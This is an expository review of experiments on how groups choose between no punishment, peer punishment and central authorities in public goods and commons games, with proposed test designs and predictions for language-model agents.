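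A vote may help partly by showing members that others want to cooperate, and partly because people accept a rule more readily when they have had a say in it. An experiment at Indiana University produced evidence for the second explanation. Forty groups of four students harvested tokens from a shared field, where the remaining tokens produced new ones. After three rounds without a rule, half of the groups voted on one, such as waiting 60 seconds before harvesting. The researchers gave each of the other groups the rule that a matching group had chosen. For the next three rounds, members of some voting groups and some non-voting groups could also fine one another.

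The groups that had voted and could fine harvested the most, and those that could fine but had not voted harvested the least. Both used fines about equally often (30 and 36 times), so the amount of punishment does not explain the difference. The researchers removed the fines for the last three rounds. Groups that had voted still kept the field going for about 210 of the 240 seconds in each round, while groups that had received both the rule and the fines from the researchers exhausted it after about 125.

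Voting alone did not help much. In 19 of the 20 groups that voted, the winning rule got only two of the four votes, and without fines the losing voters were more likely to break it. When members could fine one another, the losers complied, and some came to accept the rule. A ballot can therefore produce a rule that half the group resists, so the experimenter should record how winners and losers behave afterwards. If the program enforces the rule automatically, this resistance will not show up in the harvests.

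AI agents may not respond to a vote as people do. An experimenter can test this by giving two groups of agents the same rule, then telling one group that the rule came from their vote and the other that the program set it. To avoid deceiving the agents, the program can decide at random whether their vote counts, as Dal Bó and his colleagues did. If all agents run on the same model with the same instructions, sorting should matter less than it does among people.

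### The choice among language-model agents

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their seven agents, all running on the same model, the choice used in the 2006 experiment. Before each of the 15 contribution decisions, every agent chose between an institution with sanctions and one without. Most models played five runs, but o1-preview and o3-mini at high reasoning effort played only one each.

| Model | Choices in favor of sanctions | Average contribution (of 20) |
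|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 100% | 11.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 70.5% | 12.6 |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 42.9% | 9.3 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 |

The last five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that such models cooperate less and take part less in the sanctioning institution. The clearest case is o1-mini, whose agents increasingly left the institution and eventually gave nothing, often arguing that this would maximize their own payoff. But agents that chose sanctions more often did not always give more. Agents using o3-mini at medium effort always chose sanctions but gave only about half their tokens, while GPT-4o-mini agents gave more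 and chose sanctions much less often.

The evidence about reasoning is also narrow. All five reasoning variants were versions of only three OpenAI models. The researchers did test Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini with other game settings and a reworded prompt, and the contrast between the two remained.

The percentages for Llama, DeepSeek and GPT-4o are similar to the 93 percent of people who ended up with sanctions in the original experiment, but the models' percentages are averages over the whole game, while the figure for people is from the final round. People began at 37 percent and moved toward sanctions as they saw the results. Llama agents chose the institution without sanctions only twice in 525 decisions, so they had hardly any experience of it. They made the same choice as people without the same process of trying and comparing. A change in the environment that works by letting agents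 learn from bad experiences might therefore have little effect on them.

The agents may also have joined to reward contributors, with no interest in punishing free riders. People punished 1.66 times for every reward, but the Llama agents punished only 0.06 times and the GPT-4o agents almost never. An experimenter can test this explanation by offering punishment and rewards in separate institutions.

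The wording may also have influenced the agents. The prompt listed a "Sanction-Free Institution" first and a "Sanctioning Institution" second, and told the agents to reason deeply about the best strategy. Testing neutral names in a random order would show how much the preference depends on the labels.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the models between January and March 2025. Newer models have since replaced them, so an experimenter has to measure how often a current model's agents choose each institution before changing the environment. If nearly all of them choose sanctions from the start, as Llama's did, no condition can raise that share much further.

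Both of the game's institutions give all members equal power, so measuring demand for central control would also require a third option. The experimenter could add an institution in which an elected agent does all the punishing. Cost sharing, rewards and the chance to state a norm should be the same under peer and central punishment, so that the two differ only in who may punish.

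## Varying how accurately agents see each other's behavior

Members can punish free riders only if they can identify them. An experimenter can make this harder by having the program misreport some contributions, so that an agent that gave 20 tokens appears to have given none. Payoffs still depend on actual contributions. In experiments with people, even a few such errors change how many participants want to leave punishment to a central authority.

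### How errors undermine peer punishment

Suppose 95 percent of a group's members contribute and the program misreports 10 percent of all decisions. Out of 1,000 decisions, 95 are contributions that look like free riding, and 45 are real free riding that the program reports correctly. So about two thirds of the apparent free riders actually contributed. This share grows as the group becomes more cooperative, and once everybody contributes, anyone punished for free riding is a contributor. But if members respond by no longer punishing, free riding becomes profitable again.

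*Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2011) measured the damage in groups of three that played for 50 rounds. In each round, each person either kept 20 tokens or contributed all of them, and each contribution had a 10 percent chance of appearing as no contribution. Everyone would earn 20 tokens per round if nobody contributed and 30 if everybody did.

| Punishment available | Earnings with accurate reports | Earnings with false reports |
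|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| Removes 3 tokens per token spent | 23.7 | 19.1 |
| Removes 6 tokens per token spent | 25.5 | 23.5 |

With false reports, ordinary punishment raised average contributions from 4.0 to 9.6 tokens, but its costs outweighed the gain. This loss relative to groups without punishment is uncertain, because a test on group averages could not distinguish it from chance. Ambrus and Greiner also found that contributors were less likely to contribute again after someone punished them.

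Wrongly punished members may also take revenge by punishing others, and some members may refuse to punish anyone who could be innocent. A center can help with both problems even if it receives the same false reports, because ordinary members can no longer retaliate against one another and no longer have to decide whom to punish.

### A free choice at three levels of accuracy

Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016), in *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, tested whether errors make people more willing to accept such a center. They divided 330 people into 30 populations of eleven and randomly chose one person in each to be the authority throughout. Every four rounds, the other ten chose between no punishment, peer punishment and punishment by the authority. Those who chose the same option played a public goods game together, with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6.

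Everyone also received three tokens per round for punishment. Under peer punishment, members spent their own tokens, while the authority could spend those of all its members. Each token spent took three tokens from the target. The authority earned its members' average income before punishment, so it gained when they contributed and lost nothing by punishing.

The reports were always correct in ten populations, correct 90 percent of the time in another ten, and correct 50 percent of the time in the rest. A false report showed a different amount, chosen at random. The authority saw the same reports as its members. Before each choice of institution, however, everyone saw the true average contribution and earnings in all three institutions.

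Peer punishment was the most popular institution when reports were accurate. At 90 percent accuracy, the three institutions were about equally popular, with the authority slightly ahead, though that lead could be due to chance. At 50 percent, most people chose no punishment more often than either alternative. Accuracy had a statistically significant effect on these choices.

| Average per round | Accurate reports | 90% accurate | 50% accurate |
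|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, no punishment | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Contribution, peer punishment | 18.4 | 16.6 | 9.8 |
| Contribution, authority | 14.4 | 14.8 | 9.0 |
| Earnings, no punishment | 26.1 | 25.5 | 25.4 |
| Earnings, peer punishment | 31.6 | 28.8 | 25.9 |
| Earnings, authority | 29.2 | 27.9 | 25.7 |

Peer punishment had the highest average earnings at every accuracy level, although its lead over the authority shrank from 2.4 tokens to 0.2. But the authority treated contributors better. At 90 percent accuracy, people who had given everything received an average of 0.48 punishment points per round from their peers and 0.27 from the authority. Peers punished apparent free riders more harshly than deterrence required, at their own expense, and some of the people they punished were in fact contributors. Members were more likely to move to the other form of punishment when their institution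 punished contributors heavily, but not when it punished free riders heavily.

The authority's behavior therefore mattered. Nicklisch and colleagues called an authority good if it punished members with above-average reports less often than peers in the same population did. Only four of the ten authorities at 90 percent accuracy qualified, but in their populations central punishment was clearly the most popular choice by the end. With accurate reports, peer punishment was more popular even in populations with good authorities, attracting about two thirds of the people. The result at 90 percent accuracy comes from only four populations, and some authorities may have looked good because they happened to attract cooperative members.

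Revenge does not explain the shift toward the authority. People who were punished more in one round punished members with high reports slightly more in the next, but the effect was no stronger at 90 percent accuracy than with perfect reports. Participants did not know who had punished them, so they could not easily retaliate. Retaliation could play a larger part among AI agents that are told who punished them.

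### How much punishment deters free riding

Nicklisch and colleagues also calculated how many punishment points a selfish member must expect before free riding stops being profitable. For a member whose reported contribution is below the target, the number is

points = (10*c* − 16) × (*g* − *s*) / (3*c* × (11*λ* − 1))

where *c* is the number of citizens in the institution, *g* is the contribution the authority wants from each, *s* is the reported contribution and *λ* is the probability that a report is correct. A report at or above the target brings no punishment.

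With ten citizens and a target of 20 tokens, a citizen who gives nothing keeps 20 tokens but loses 3.2 from their share of the pool, for a net gain of 16.8. Each point removes three tokens, so 5.6 points cancel the gain if reports are always correct.

Errors make each punishment point less effective, because contributors can also be reported as having given nothing. At 50 percent accuracy, a free rider has a 50 percent chance of a zero report, and a full contributor has a 5 percent chance, since false reports are spread evenly over the ten other possible amounts. The punishment for a zero report affects the choice between giving everything and giving nothing only through this difference of 45 percentage points, so it must rise to 5.6 / 0.45, or 12.4 points. At 90 percent accuracy, the difference is 89 percentage points, and 6.3 punishment points are enough.

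| Accuracy | Points for a report of zero | Expected points per round if all ten give everything | Tokens this destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 6.3 | 3.5 | 14 |
| 50% | 12.4 | 34.2 | 137 |

The last two columns include the smaller punishments for false reports between 2 and 18 tokens. Ten citizens give the authority a budget of 30 points per round. At 50 percent accuracy, it would need more than that on average even with no free riders, and about 40 points with one. The budget is always enough to enforce full contributions only if accuracy is above 58 percent.

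A larger budget would not solve the problem. Each point destroys four tokens, one from the other members and three from the target, so 34.2 points destroy 137 tokens, more than the 120 that full cooperation creates. The authority could enforce contributions of 16 tokens within its budget, but mistaken punishment would then destroy about 90 of the 96 tokens that cooperation creates, leaving a selfish person almost no reason to join.

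At 50 percent accuracy, the actual authorities punished people with low reports far less than the formula requires, and nearly as much as people with high reports. At 90 percent, their punishments were close to the predicted amounts.

An experimenter should do this calculation before running AI agents. If the center lacks the resources to deter free riding, agents may reject it for that reason alone, and the experimenter will not learn whether they would accept a center that could deter it.

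### When peers and the authority see different reports

Markussen, Putterman and Wang (2017), in *Governing Collective Action in the Face of Observational Error*, separately varied what peers and the authority could see. Students in Hangzhou, China, played in groups of five and either kept 20 tokens or contributed them all. After trying both systems, the groups voted four times between peer punishment and a computer that fined every reported free rider 16 tokens and charged each member a fixed fee of three tokens per round. In the conditions with errors, the program misreported 10 percent of decisions, so some free riders looked like contributors and some contributors looked like free riders.

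| Who received false reports | Votes won by the computer |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 52% |
| Only peers | 92% |
| Only the computer | 31% |
| Both | 71% |

Groups favored whichever system had better information. The increase from 52 to 71 percent when both systems had equally poor information would be more surprising, but the evidence for it is weaker. Each condition had only 11 or 12 groups, and the difference was statistically significant in just one of the four votes. In a parallel experiment that let people give any number of tokens, the difference was significant in the last two votes.

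False reports lowered average earnings by about 20 percent when peers punished, compared with 12 percent when the computer punished. Giving nothing saved a player 12 tokens. With accurate reports, free riders lost 11.2 tokens more to peer punishment than contributors did, which nearly canceled that gain. With false reports, the difference fell to 6.8 tokens because peers punished more contributors and punished free riders less.

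Markussen and colleagues attribute the milder punishment to people's reluctance to hurt someone who might be innocent. But in Ambrus and Greiner's 2011 experiment, people used ordinary punishment more than twice as much when reports could be false. So errors can make peers too harsh or too lenient, and either problem could make a central authority more attractive.

Lower earnings explain only part of the votes for the computer. When peers alone received false reports, support for the computer rose by 39 percentage points. It still rose by 19 to 24 points after the researchers accounted for each group's earlier earnings under both systems. The researchers suggest that people dislike being punished unfairly by someone who could have chosen not to, and dislike having to make such decisions themselves. The experiment did not measure these feelings directly, so other reasons could explain the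 remaining increase.

The later journal version, *Algorithmic Leviathan or Individual Choice* (Markussen, Putterman and Wang, 2023), still concludes that errors can favor the authority when it observes behavior no more accurately than peers do. It emphasizes the reluctance to punish more than the 2017 draft, and connects the result to whether people will trust machines with morally difficult decisions. The percentages above come from the 2017 draft.

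Because the computer's fines were automatic, these votes show a demand to replace peer punishment, but not necessarily a demand for a ruler.

### What a center does when nobody chose it

Centralized punishment can be popular without making a group more cooperative. Fischer and colleagues assigned 48 groups to either peer punishment or a single punisher, with reports of contributors' behavior that were correct 100, 75 or 50 percent of the time. Each group had four contributors and a fifth member who received a share of the pool but could not contribute. This fifth member was the punisher in the single-punisher groups and only watched in the peer groups.

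The single punisher did not raise contributions at any level of accuracy. At 75 percent accuracy, peers punished much more in the first half of the game, and their groups contributed more in the second half. Overall earnings did not differ significantly between the systems. With only eight groups per condition, the experiment could have missed moderate differences.

This does not contradict the results of Nicklisch and colleagues, who measured which institution people preferred. A central authority that spares contributors can attract members even if it does not increase total giving. Participants in the study by Nicklisch and colleagues could also leave a bad authority, while those in the experiment by Fischer and colleagues had to stay. The authorities' incentives differed too, because the one in the Fischer experiment had to pay for punishment from their own earnings.

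Ambrus and Greiner (2019), in *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, assigned 480 people in groups of five to one of three punishment systems. Members punished individually, a randomly drawn member's decision became binding for the group, or punishment required votes from three of the other four members. In the conditions with errors, each contribution had a 10 percent chance of appearing as no contribution. Each member would earn 50 points per round if nobody contributed and 75 if everyone did.

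| Who decided on punishment | Earnings with accurate reports | Earnings with false reports |
|---|---|---|
| Each member separately | 53.7 | 50.9 |
| One random member | 49.6 | 45.9 |
| A majority | 65.2 | 58.0 |

The random punisher did no better than peers, but majority voting did better than both. A member who wanted to punish a contributor could rarely find two others who agreed. With false reports, members whom the record correctly showed as contributors lost an average of 2.1 points per round to individual punishment, but only 0.2 under voting. Voting did not protect contributors whom the record wrongly showed as free riders.

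The computer picked a punisher at random for each target after everyone had decided, so that person could not build a reputation as a permanent authority might. The comparison is still relevant to centralization. If agents can choose only between peer punishment and a center, those who want protection from bad punishers will choose the center, even if they would rather vote on each punishment. Adding a majority-vote option would distinguish agents who want only this protection from those who want one agent in charge.

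### Why demand for a center can rise and then fall

When reports of behavior are perfect, contributors have little to fear from peers, so they have little reason to give up their own power to punish. A few errors expose contributors to wrongful punishment, which a central authority that punishes with restraint can reduce. With many errors, nobody can tell contributors from free riders well enough to deter free riding without excessive losses, and having no punishment becomes more attractive.

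The first choices in the experiment by Nicklisch and colleagues fit this pattern. Before anyone had punished or been punished, 13 percent of participants chose the authority when reports were perfect, 21 percent when they were 90 percent accurate and 7 percent when they were 50 percent accurate. Participants may have anticipated some of these effects from the instructions alone. But three levels of accuracy are too few to locate the peak in demand for the authority, which would probably move if punishment became cheaper or stronger.

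The pattern also depends on which options groups can choose from. The groups in Hangzhou could not vote for having no punishment, so even with very poor reports they would have had to choose between punishment by peers and punishment by the computer. The pattern also depends on whose information gets worse. If the center still sees everything correctly while peers see less and less, there is no obvious reason for members to want it less. And if members cannot see whom the center punishes, as with a manager who punishes in secret, they may be unable to tell a restrained center from an abusive one.

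### A prediction for language-model agents

All of these results come from people. Neither GovSim nor the sanctioning game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave to language models varied the accuracy of reports, so those experiments cannot show whether AI agents react the same way.

AI agents may respond to false reports differently from people. Several of the models in that sanctioning game seldom punished, so false reports would lead them to punish few innocent agents. An agent might also calculate how likely an apparent free rider is to be innocent, as in the example with 1,000 decisions, and hold back where a person would punish in anger. On the other hand, a prompt that warns of false reports could make a central authority sound safer, even if the authority receives the same reports as everyone else.

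To test the human pattern, an experimenter could offer agents no punishment, peer punishment and punishment by one agent, with the last two differing only in who may punish. The experimenter would then register this prediction before the runs:

When peers and the center receive the same reports, more agents will choose the center if those reports are 90 percent accurate than if they are 100 or 50 percent accurate. Even more will choose it if 10 percent of the peers' reports are false but the center's are all accurate. If only the center receives 10 percent false reports, fewer agents will choose it than when everyone's reports are perfect.

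The first sentence would be wrong if demand stayed the same, fell at 90 percent accuracy, or kept rising as accuracy fell to 50 percent. The experimenter should state in advance how large a difference counts. In the Hangzhou groups, support rose by 19 percentage points when both sides received false reports, but 23 groups were too few to establish that difference clearly.

To test the cause of any rise in demand, the experimenter should also register the prediction that peers will punish full contributors more than the center does at 90 percent accuracy. If demand rises without this difference, the agents may be reacting to the warning about errors or may want to avoid punishing others themselves. If hardly any agent punishes, the runs cannot test the predicted cause.

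Researchers should analyze first and final choices separately. The first choice shows what the agent expects from the instructions, and the final one also reflects how its peers and the center have treated it. Researchers should also specify in the registration whether all agents see the same false report and whether an agent learns that the program misreported its own contribution. The participants in Hangzhou learned this after each round, while those in the experiment by Nicklisch and colleagues did not. An agent that knows others saw a false report can blame the punishment on the error, but one that does not know may conclude that its peers punish contributors on purpose.

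## Varying the cost and strength of enforcement

Somebody has to pay for enforcement even when everyone sees behavior accurately. An experimenter can vary the authority's fixed fee, the harm each token of punishment does, whether the authority also punishes members who refuse to fund it, and how much members differ in their ability to punish.

### Comparing the fee with the surplus

Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2011), in *Self-Organization for Collective Action*, varied the fee in an experiment with 260 people in Copenhagen. They played in groups of five with 20 points each and a multiplier of 2. After four rounds without punishment, each group voted six times, always between two of three options, and played four rounds under the winner:

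- no punishment
- peer punishment, in which each point spent took four points from the target
- an automatic fine on every point that a member kept

The fine came with a fixed fee that every member paid each round. Depending on the group, the fee was 2 or 8 points, and the fine was 0.8 or 0.4 points per point kept.

A member who keeps a point instead of contributing it gains 0.6 points. The 0.8 fine exceeds this gain, so even a selfish member contributes everything, but under the 0.4 fine a selfish member keeps everything and accepts the fine.

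| Rule | What selfish members give | What they earn at a fee of 2 | What they earn at a fee of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment or peer punishment (no fee) | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Fine of 0.8 | 20 | 38 | 32 |
| Fine of 0.4 | 0 | 10 | 4 |

Full cooperation raises each member's earnings from 20 to 40, a surplus of 20 points. Selfish members should therefore accept the strong fine at any fee below 20, and reject the weak one even if it has no fee. The actual groups voted differently. These are the results of the last vote on each pair of options:

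| Fine and fee offered | Chose the fine over no punishment | Chose the fine over peer punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Strong fine, fee of 2 | 86% | 57% |
| Strong fine, fee of 8 | 33% | 33% |
| Weak fine, fee of 2 | 43% | 29% |
| Weak fine, fee of 8 | 17% | 0% |

At a fee of 8, two thirds of the groups rejected a strong fine that would have earned selfish members 12 extra points per round after the fee. This was reasonable, because people cooperate somewhat even without punishment. In the groups with this option, members gave more than 11 points on average when there was no punishment, and so earned about 31. Under the strong fine they gave about 19 and earned 39, minus a fine of 0.8 for the point they kept. The strong fine therefore raised earnings by only about 7 points, less than the fee.

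The highest fee worth paying is therefore what members earn with the authority, before the fee, minus what they earn under the best alternative. By the end, the best alternative was often peer punishment. When the fee was 2, groups that had chosen peer punishment over the strong fine earned 38.7 points per member per round in the last four rounds, while groups that had chosen the fine earned 36.2. When the fee was 8, they earned 37.1 and 29.5 respectively.

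These gaps may partly reflect differences between the groups that chose peer punishment and those that didn't, and the vote itself may also have helped. When Markussen and colleagues imposed peer punishment on six other groups, members earned 22.7 points per round, compared with 35.6 for members of four groups that had voted for it after the same sequence of rules.

The strength of the fine mattered more as people gained experience. In the first vote between fines and no punishment, a fee of 2 instead of 8 raised the probability that a group chose the fine by about 53 percentage points, while the strength of the fine had no clear effect. In the final vote, between fines and peer punishment, the lower fee and a stronger fine each raised that probability by about 30 points. An experimenter who records only first choices could miss the effect of strength.

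### Letting groups set the fine

In the Copenhagen experiment, the researchers decided that the fine would fall on free riders. *State or Nature?* (Kamei, Putterman and Tyran, 2014) let groups decide this themselves. Students at Brown University played almost the same game and voted between peer punishment and fines. Groups that chose fines then voted each round on whether to fine members for points kept or points contributed, and on how much to fine them per point, from 0 to 1.2 points. The fee was either 0 or 5.

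About 13 percent of individual votes were for fining contributions, but these voters almost always lost. In the 2 percent of cases where they won, the group set the fine at zero. When groups fined points kept, they chose, 90 percent of the time, a rate high enough to deter selfish members. People who had earlier punished generous members were more likely to vote for fining contributions.

The two experiments together cover four fees. Of the Copenhagen groups, the table includes only those offered the strong fine, and it combines their two votes between fines and peer punishment.

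| Fee per member and round | Share of the 20-point surplus | Groups choosing fines over peer punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Brown) | 0% | 86% |
| 2 (Copenhagen) | 10% | 57% |
| 5 (Brown) | 25% | 28% |
| 8 (Copenhagen) | 40% | 25% |

Selfish voters would always choose fines. Results from the different universities are only loosely comparable because the rules and participants differed, but the fee had a large effect within each experiment.

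Fear of revenge did not lead people to choose the authority. In additional groups with a fee of 5, Kamei and colleagues gave members permanent identities and showed them who had punished whom, so that they could retaliate. Peer punishment remained popular and worked at least as well as before.

In both experiments, a program collected the fines. People may be willing to pay less for enforcement by a member, who might abuse the power to fine.

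### Changing the harm done per token

Stronger peer punishment should make an authority less necessary. In the Copenhagen game, a free rider gains 12 points by keeping all 20 instead of contributing them. A punisher can cancel that gain by spending 3 points if each point spent removes four, but must spend 12 if each removes only one. Once the free rider starts to contribute, every other member gains 8 points per round, so the punisher recovers 3 points within one round but needs two rounds to recover 12.

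Stronger punishment also does more damage when members misuse it. Markussen and colleagues cite an experiment by Matthias Sutter, Stefan Haigner and Martin Kocher (2010) in which people were more likely to vote for peer punishment when each token spent on it removed one token from the target than when it removed three. They suggest that people are afraid to give strangers that much power to punish. Stronger peer punishment could therefore raise or lower demand for a center, depending on whether members expect peers to punish contributors or free riders.

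### Punishing those who do not fund enforcement

The fee in the votes above was compulsory once a group had chosen fines. Under pool punishment, members can refuse to pay the tax, so the authority may also have to fine those who do.

*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) explains why such fines work better with pool punishment than with peer punishment. When everyone contributes to the common good, peer punishers have nobody to punish, so they look the same as contributors who would never punish. The number of non-punishers can then grow by chance until free riders can return safely. Pool punishers pay in advance, so anyone who refuses to pay is visible even when there are no free riders.

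The researchers simulated players who copied whoever earned more. In the limiting case they solved mathematically, peer punishers make up about 95 percent of a population of 100 in the long run if only free riders are punished. If players who do not fund or carry out punishment are punished too, pool punishers take over completely. They then pay the tax every round even when there is nobody to punish, so the group gives up some of its earnings for stability. These results also require that players can stay out of the game for a small, safe income, because free riders win when participation is compulsory.

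In *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2015) tested the theory with 238 students in Vienna. In each of 50 rounds, members of 18 groups chose between no punishment, peer punishment, pool punishment and staying out. Pool punishers paid 0.5 units each, and every offender lost one unit per payer. If all five members of a pool pay, a member who stops paying saves 0.5 units. That member then loses 4 units if the pool punishes those who don't pay for it, but nothing if it punishes only free riders.

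| | Pool fines only free riders | Pool also fines tax refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the pool, round 1 | 31% | 36% |
| Chose the pool, round 50 | 19% | 63% |
| Chose peer punishment, round 1 | 56% | 55% |
| Chose peer punishment, round 50 | 48% | 33% |
| Decisions to contribute, all rounds | 49% | 88% |
| Groups that settled on the pool | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

Players started with similar preferences under both rules, but their preferences diverged as they saw the results. This supports the theory, although peer punishment persisted more often than the theory predicts. Three of the nine groups settled on it even when the pool fined tax refusers.

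In the earlier experiment by Traulsen and colleagues, eight groups could use both forms of punishment in the same round. Before tax refusers faced fines, players used the pool slightly more than peer punishment, contrary to the theory. Once the fines began, most players in a group paid the tax in 87.5 percent of the last ten rounds, and peer punishment almost disappeared. These groups all played without the fines first, so experience may explain part of the change. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each group only one of the two rules.

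Peer punishers do nothing when everyone cooperates, so an experimenter should ask agents which system they want instead of inferring it from how often they punish.

### Moving or voting

People may refuse to join an authority that fines people for not paying its tax, yet vote to impose it on everyone. Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment*, tested this with 25 groups of five students in Kiel. All groups first tried two authorities, one that fined only free riders and one that also fined tax refusers. Average earnings were €0.63 per round when only free riders were fined and €0.86 when tax refusers were fined too.

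Members of ten groups could then choose a rule individually in every round, while the other 15 groups each took one majority vote that bound all members for 15 rounds. Twelve of those 15 groups voted to fine tax refusers. In the groups with individual choice, at least half the members chose this rule at the start in only two of the ten, although all ten groups had earned more under it. The share of members choosing it rose to 55 percent in the last five rounds.

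Hilbe and colleagues suggest that people accept limits on themselves more readily when the same limits apply to others. But the vote also committed people for 15 rounds, while those who chose individually could change their minds after each round. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could add a condition with a vote every round or one with an individual choice that lasts 15 rounds.

Fining tax refusers raised earnings in Kiel but lowered them by about a third in an earlier experiment by Traulsen and colleagues. The size of the tax explains much of the difference. Full cooperation earned each player €1.05 before tax in both experiments. In the Traulsen experiment, each payer owed €0.50 and kept €0.55. In Kiel, the payers split most of the cost, so if all five paid, each owed €0.15 and kept €0.90.

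### When one member can punish more cheaply

Differences in strength can produce a single punisher without a vote. Diekmann and Przepiorka put 216 students in groups of four that changed every round. One member could steal 50 units from each of the other three. If at least one of the three paid a cost, everyone got their money back. In some groups, all three faced the same cost. In others, the cost was 10 units higher for two of the three, which made the third the strong member.

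| Cost of punishing | Someone punished the thief | Exactly one member did | Thefts when punished thieves also paid a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 for all three | 73% | 50% | 39% |
| 25 for one, 35 for two | 81% | 66% | 21% |
| 55 for all three | 44% | 35% | 63% |
| 55 for one, 65 for two | 60% | 53% | 41% |

Making punishment more expensive for two members improved enforcement because everyone could see who should act. This worked even at a cost of 55 units, more than the 50 that the strong member recovered.

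This depends on one punisher being enough. Diekmann and Przepiorka note that groups seem to find it harder to coordinate without talking when the effect of punishment grows with every token spent. It is also uncertain how a strong member affects demand for an official center. That member is an obvious candidate for the role, but if it already punishes everyone who steals, the others have less reason to transfer any rights.

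### Predictions for AI agents

A program can watch an agent and send it messages at little cost. Whether this favors centralized control depends on whose costs fall. In the Copenhagen study, members paid the fee only if they chose the authority, so a lower fee made central enforcement more attractive. In the simulation by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, members of a center split a fixed cost, so joining would save almost nothing if that cost fell to nearly zero for everyone.

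Low costs should favor central over peer punishment. Most human groups chose central fines when there was no fee, even though peer punishment would have cost them nothing whenever everyone cooperated. Language models also seem to gain little from peer punishment. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, the option to punish lowered final-round contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, while it raised them by about 12 among people. Bin Tareaf found that the option lowered contributions in four of the nine models where the comparison was possible. If punishment does not make agents cooperate, lowering its cost will not help peers replace a center.

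Agents may also prefer penalties that they do not have to carry out themselves. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, let six agents propose rules and vote on them. In 30 runs across three environments, the agents never proposed that members pay to punish one another, but they did propose a 5 percent penalty for contributing too little. The researchers conclude that self-governing agents are reluctant to punish their own members, but this rule suggests that the agents may instead be reluctant to pay for punishment individually. In the public goods game, the program also removed the poorest agent every ten rounds, so spending tokens on punishment was dangerous.

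Fear of revenge could increase agents' demand for a central authority even if they rarely take revenge. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, the punishment an agent received was almost unrelated to how much it dealt out in the next round. Yet *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) quotes an agent that decided not to punish because punishing might start "a cycle of retaliation". Everyone had contributed in that round, so the agent had little reason to punish.

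Stronger penalties can still make some agents cooperate. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), higher punishment costs led agents to switch to cooperative strategies. But the prompts described each agent's strategy, so the result does not show what agents would do without those descriptions.

An experimenter could register these predictions and change one cost at a time:

| Change | Prediction |
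|---|---|
| Lower only the center's fee | More agents choose the center, with the largest shift near the fee at which it stops being worth paying for |
| Lower a fixed cost that agents could share by joining a center | Fewer agents join |
| Make peer punishment remove more tokens | Fewer agents choose the center if peers punish free riders, more if they punish contributors |
| Let the pool fine agents that refuse to fund it | More agents pay, and more accept the rule in a binding vote than by moving individually |
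| Make punishment cheaper for one agent | That agent does most of the punishing, even if all agents keep the same rights |

The experimenter should measure what agents earn under each rule without a fee before choosing the fees. If agents already give 18 of 20 points without punishment in the Copenhagen game, even a perfect authority can add only 2 points per agent, so a fee of 5 would test whether they accept a loss. The fee must also reduce the agents' payoffs, because monitoring is free to them if only the experimenter pays for the computing.

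## Varying scarcity, overuse and outside threat

How much an authority can earn for its members depends on the state of the resource, so scarcity looks like an obvious reason to centralize control. But the word covers several different conditions. Suppose five agents fish a full lake, and the fish they leave double each month, up to the lake's limit. Each condition in this table results in a lake with 80 tons at the start of the second month:

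| Condition | Limit | What happens in the first month |
|---|---|---|
| Small stock | 80 tons | The agents take 40 tons, and the other 40 double |
| Declining stock | 100 tons | The agents take 50 tons, and a disease kills 10 of the other 50 |
| Visible overuse | 100 tons | Two agents take 15 tons each and three take 10 each |
| Too little for everyone | 80 tons | The agents take 40 tons but need 45 to survive |
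| Rival group | 100 tons | The agents take 50 tons, and boats from another group take 10 |

An agent that sees only the number 80 cannot tell these conditions apart, but they give it different reasons to accept or reject a ruler. A ruler could stop members who overfish. After a disease, there is no one to stop, although the agents may still need to agree on smaller catches. If the lake is small but stays full, the agents have less to gain from any institution. If the fish cannot keep everyone alive, a ruler may decide who starves, which could make members more afraid of having one. If a rival group is taking the fish, a ruler inside the group has no power over the rival's boats.

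Experiments do not support a simple rule that scarcity leads to centralization. The best evidence for such a link concerns overuse.

### Overuse and votes for a leader

David Messick and colleagues tested the effect of overuse in 1983 with 80 students in groups of six. The students harvested from a pool that regrew, and tried to take as much as possible without exhausting it. The researchers gave them false reports about the other members' harvests, so that a third of the students believed the others were taking too much, a third too little, and a third the right amount. Students could then vote to replace free access to the pool with a leader. More of them voted for a leader when they believed the others were overusing the pool.

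Because the researchers invented the reports, the difference in votes cannot come from real differences in the groups' behavior. But overuse also threatens the pool, so these students may have wanted to restrain greedy members or simply to preserve the resource.

Unequal harvests may matter too. Kopelman and colleagues, who reviewed this experiment and later ones, conclude that groups opt for a leader when they have managed a resource badly and some members have harvested more than others.

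A vote between a leader and free access can also exaggerate how much people want a leader. *Preference for decision structures in a social dilemma situation* (Rutte and Wilke, 1985) varied overuse and the inequality of harvests, but asked people about five ways of making decisions rather than two. People liked unanimity and a large majority best, followed by a small majority and each person deciding alone, with a leader who decides for everyone last. Overuse and inequality affected only how much people liked having a leader or deciding alone. Overuse can therefore change how much people want a leader even when they would still rather decide together.

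Later experiments added more alternatives. According to Webb's *Decision-making about the resolution of social dilemmas*, Charles Samuelson (1993) offered a leader, separate shares of the resource and a cap on each harvest. Van Vugt (2002) concludes in *Central, Individual, or Collective Control?*, from this experiment and Rutte and Wilke's, that adopting a central authority was very unpopular when members could make rules among themselves.

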